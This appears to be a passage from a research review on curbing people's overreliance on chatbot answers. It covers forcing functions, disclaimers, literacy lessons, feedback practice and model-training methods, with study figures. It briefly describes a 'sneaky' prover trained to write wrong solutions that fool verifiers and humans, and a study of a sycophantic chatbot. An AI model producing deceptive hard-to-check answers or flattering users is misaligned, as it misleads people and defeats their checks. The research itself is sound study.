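Even a remedy that widens the gap may not be worth having, because a good chatbot gives many more right answers than wrong ones. If a remedy lowers both rates, it raises this user's score only when

fall in acceptance of wrong answers ÷ fall in acceptance of right answers > a ÷ (1 − a)

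where a is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right. When the chatbot is right half the time, as in many experiments, the ratio has to be above 1. At 80 per cent accuracy it has to be above 4, and at 95 per cent above 19. A smaller ratio will do where accepting a wrong answer is much more harmful than rejecting a right one, as with the dose of a drug.

### Making people stop and think

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people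 saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people in the three forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient on those questions from 8 to 27 per cent, but the share was 49 per cent among people without AI.

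Over all the questions, however, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs (57 per cent against 56). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. People must have lost most of that gain on the other questions, where, by a rough calculation, their accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether answering first works better than waiting.

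People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. When the AI was wrong, they chose the best replacement 11 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent. For everyone else the figure rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made people defer to the AI more.

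Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered neither.

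Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions that ask people to examine assumptions, though their results only weakly support this. People who got these questions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but they did significantly better only than people who got "what if" questions, not than people who got none. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions were associated with lower odds of a correct judgment than no questions.

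### Disclaimers and doubtful passages

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. They had 400 people answer each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answer again. Everyone answered first, so the experiment doesn't test that step. It compared plain advice with three alternatives:

- **Disclaimer:** the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information.
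- **Highlighting:** red and pink marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Implicit answer:** the advice argued for an answer without stating it.

Two of the questions were hard reasoning problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People whose first answer differed from the advice switched to it at these rates:

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
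| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between the two rates. Highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14. Changes of that size would help the user in the example above only if the AI were right less than about 56 per cent of the time. The implicit answer lowered the two rates by 19 and 8 points, which would help that user only if the AI were right less than about 70 per cent of the time.

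Highlighting may have done poorly because it marked improbable words, and a false claim can consist entirely of probable ones. People also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. The implicit answer slowed them down, especially when they had to finish a calculation themselves.

The disclaimer may not help with other tasks. It did not significantly improve the balance when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers on AI information did little to reduce trust, and some readers took them as a sign of honesty. One said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

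Warnings can also change what people think of a chatbot without changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11, but had no significant effect on how right people felt (0.08 lower; 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.19 lower to 0.03 higher) or on their willingness to repair the relationship. A small benefit is possible, but a large one is very unlikely.

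Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may think a general warning applies to others but not to themselves. This could explain why the disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which named the position the chatbot would argue for, worked much better.

### Teaching people about AI

Short lessons can have the same problem as general warnings. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Before the puzzles, about half of the students spent around four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction.

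| | General introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 56% | 49% |

The lesson reduced students' acceptance of right answers more than twice as much as their acceptance of wrong ones, and only the drop for right answers was statistically significant. Yet the students who took it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. Across both groups, students who rejected a wrong answer went on to solve the puzzle only about a third of the time.

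These figures come from only 36 students, so they are imprecise. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments, by Chiang and Yin and by Morrill and Noetel, in which a short text did reduce overreliance. But simply urging people to be sceptical seems not to work. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an account from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two image-classification experiments in which calls for scepticism tended to worsen people's performance.

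Longer or more active teaching may do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy teaching improved how students managed their use of an LLM in a science task. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a model in training afterwards rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated theirs (55.2 against 51.4). But as the Estonian students show, self-ratings are weak evidence of better judgment.

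People who know more about AI can be worse at judging their own performance when they use it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports research in which people using ChatGPT overestimated their performance, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it most. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Confident people may instead learn more about AI, or rate their knowledge of it more highly.

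Another approach is to give people feedback on how well they are thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested this on learners using an AI assistant and reports that they handed less of the work to the AI. But across the 704 participants, the type of support made no significant difference to how well people predicted their own test scores or how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

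### Practice with feedback

People can learn how reliable a particular AI is if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 reasoning questions and then get an AI's advice on five of them. In one experiment, the AI argued for either the right answer on all of the first four of these five questions or the wrong answer on all four. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question.

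The fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and this time the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who discussed the questions with the AI, these shares adopted its wrong answer:

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

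Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much students relied on it. With feedback, they relied far less on the AI that had been wrong than on the one that had been right. They had learned which AI to trust, but not how to recognise a bad answer. After seeing the AI get four questions right, two-thirds of them gave up a right answer because of it, though they had been 95 per cent sure of that answer on average.

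Feedback therefore helps people judge how much to trust a system overall more than it helps them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Even their overall trust can be slow to adjust. In an earlier experiment, an AI that had just been wrong four times still persuaded 61 per cent of students on a fifth question they were unsure about, even though they had received feedback.

Practice is probably most useful when a chatbot's errors follow a pattern. A law student who checks 20 answers might learn that a chatbot explains legal terms well but misquotes judgments, and could then check only the quotations. Using a chatbot without such checks is no substitute. Rani and colleagues found that four weeks of use brought no lasting improvement in how well people judged news.

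### Training models to be believed only when they are right

Developers can also change the model, so that its wording tells users more about which answers to accept. Ordinary preference training rewards an answer for winning over a judge, even when the answer is wrong. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, changed the reward so that a model loses by being believed when it is wrong. Their method has four steps:

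1. The model being trained, the speaker, writes several answers to a trivia question whose correct answer is known.
2. A second model, the listener, reads each one and accepts or rejects it.
3. The researchers compare the listener's decisions with the correct answer. A right answer that the listener accepts is a success, and so is a wrong one that it rejects. A right answer that it rejects or a wrong one that it accepts is a failure.
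4. Preference training moves the speaker towards answers like the successes and away from answers like the failures.

Suppose the speaker wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it answers "It's definitely Sydney", the listener will probably accept the answer, which counts as a failure. If it answers "Possibly Sydney, but I'm not sure", the listener will probably reject the answer, which counts as a success. The speaker can't do well by hedging every answer, because the listener would then reject the right ones too.

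Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models this way, the largest being Llama3-70B. After training, the models' wording better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the models declined to answer more often. When people took the listener's place, they accepted 47 per cent fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones as before. This method meets the test at any level of accuracy and requires no extra effort from users. But the models are now old, and trivia questions have short answers that a researcher can mark automatically. A long answer about a tenancy dispute may contain ten claims, each deserving a different degree of confidence.

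### Training models to write reasoning that people can check

Readers could also reject more wrong answers if the reasoning were easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. A small model, the verifier, stood in for that reader:

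1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover, a more capable model, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality. If the verifier accepted any solution with numbered steps, the sneaky prover would number its steps, and the verifier would have to learn to check the steps themselves. The helpful prover then has to write steps that pass this check.

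During training, the helpful prover got more problems right and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's, so the same process also produces a model whose mistakes are unusually hard to spot.

Training a model to give answers that are both correct and checkable can make it less accurate than training it only to be correct, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by using two models. One solves the problem and stays unchanged during training, while the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The solutions became easier to follow with no loss of accuracy, but the researchers left a proper test with human readers for later.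 Both methods also need training problems with known answers, which are common in maths but scarce in personal advice.

### Who would have to adopt the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost to the user | Who would adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first or waiting | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no overall gain; later results mixed | Time and effort on every question | Developers, employers |
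| Disclaimers and warnings | A gain on one of two tasks; little or no effect elsewhere | Almost none | Developers, lawmakers |
| Short lessons | Mixed; one small experiment found harm | A few minutes | Schools, employers |
| Practice with feedback | Good evidence that it teaches people which AI to trust, but not which answer | Several rounds, with known answers | Schools, employers, developers |
| Listener-aware training | Fewer wrong answers accepted and as many right ones, on trivia | More answers of "I don't know" | Developers |
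| Training for checkable reasoning | Better checking by people with little time | Reading the reasoning | Developers |

The two kinds of model training look the most promising because they give readers better information instead of only making them warier. But only developers can do this training, and they may lose business by making users more careful. In the experiment with sycophancy warnings, the banner also made people less inclined to use the chatbot again. All three of Bo and colleagues' alternatives made the advice seem less helpful. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that 577 people were willing to pay less for an AI tool after seeing it make more errors, so a company that showed customers its chatbot's mistakes for practice might have to charge less.

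Users can also prefer the wrong design. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, participants found the "what if" questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, but the "what if" group accepted more flawed drafts than any other group. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

Developers also have some reasons to adopt these remedies. Warren and colleagues found that people lose a good deal of trust in a chatbot after it makes a confident mistake. A law firm that has to pay for its lawyers' errors should prefer a model that sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong, but the firm needs a way to identify one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the most helpful kind of support seemed to vary from task to task, and argues that researchers should report people's responses to right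 and wrong AI outputs separately. If developers published how often people believe their chatbots' right answers and how often they believe the wrong ones, a firm could choose a chatbot that its lawyers would believe mainly when it was right.
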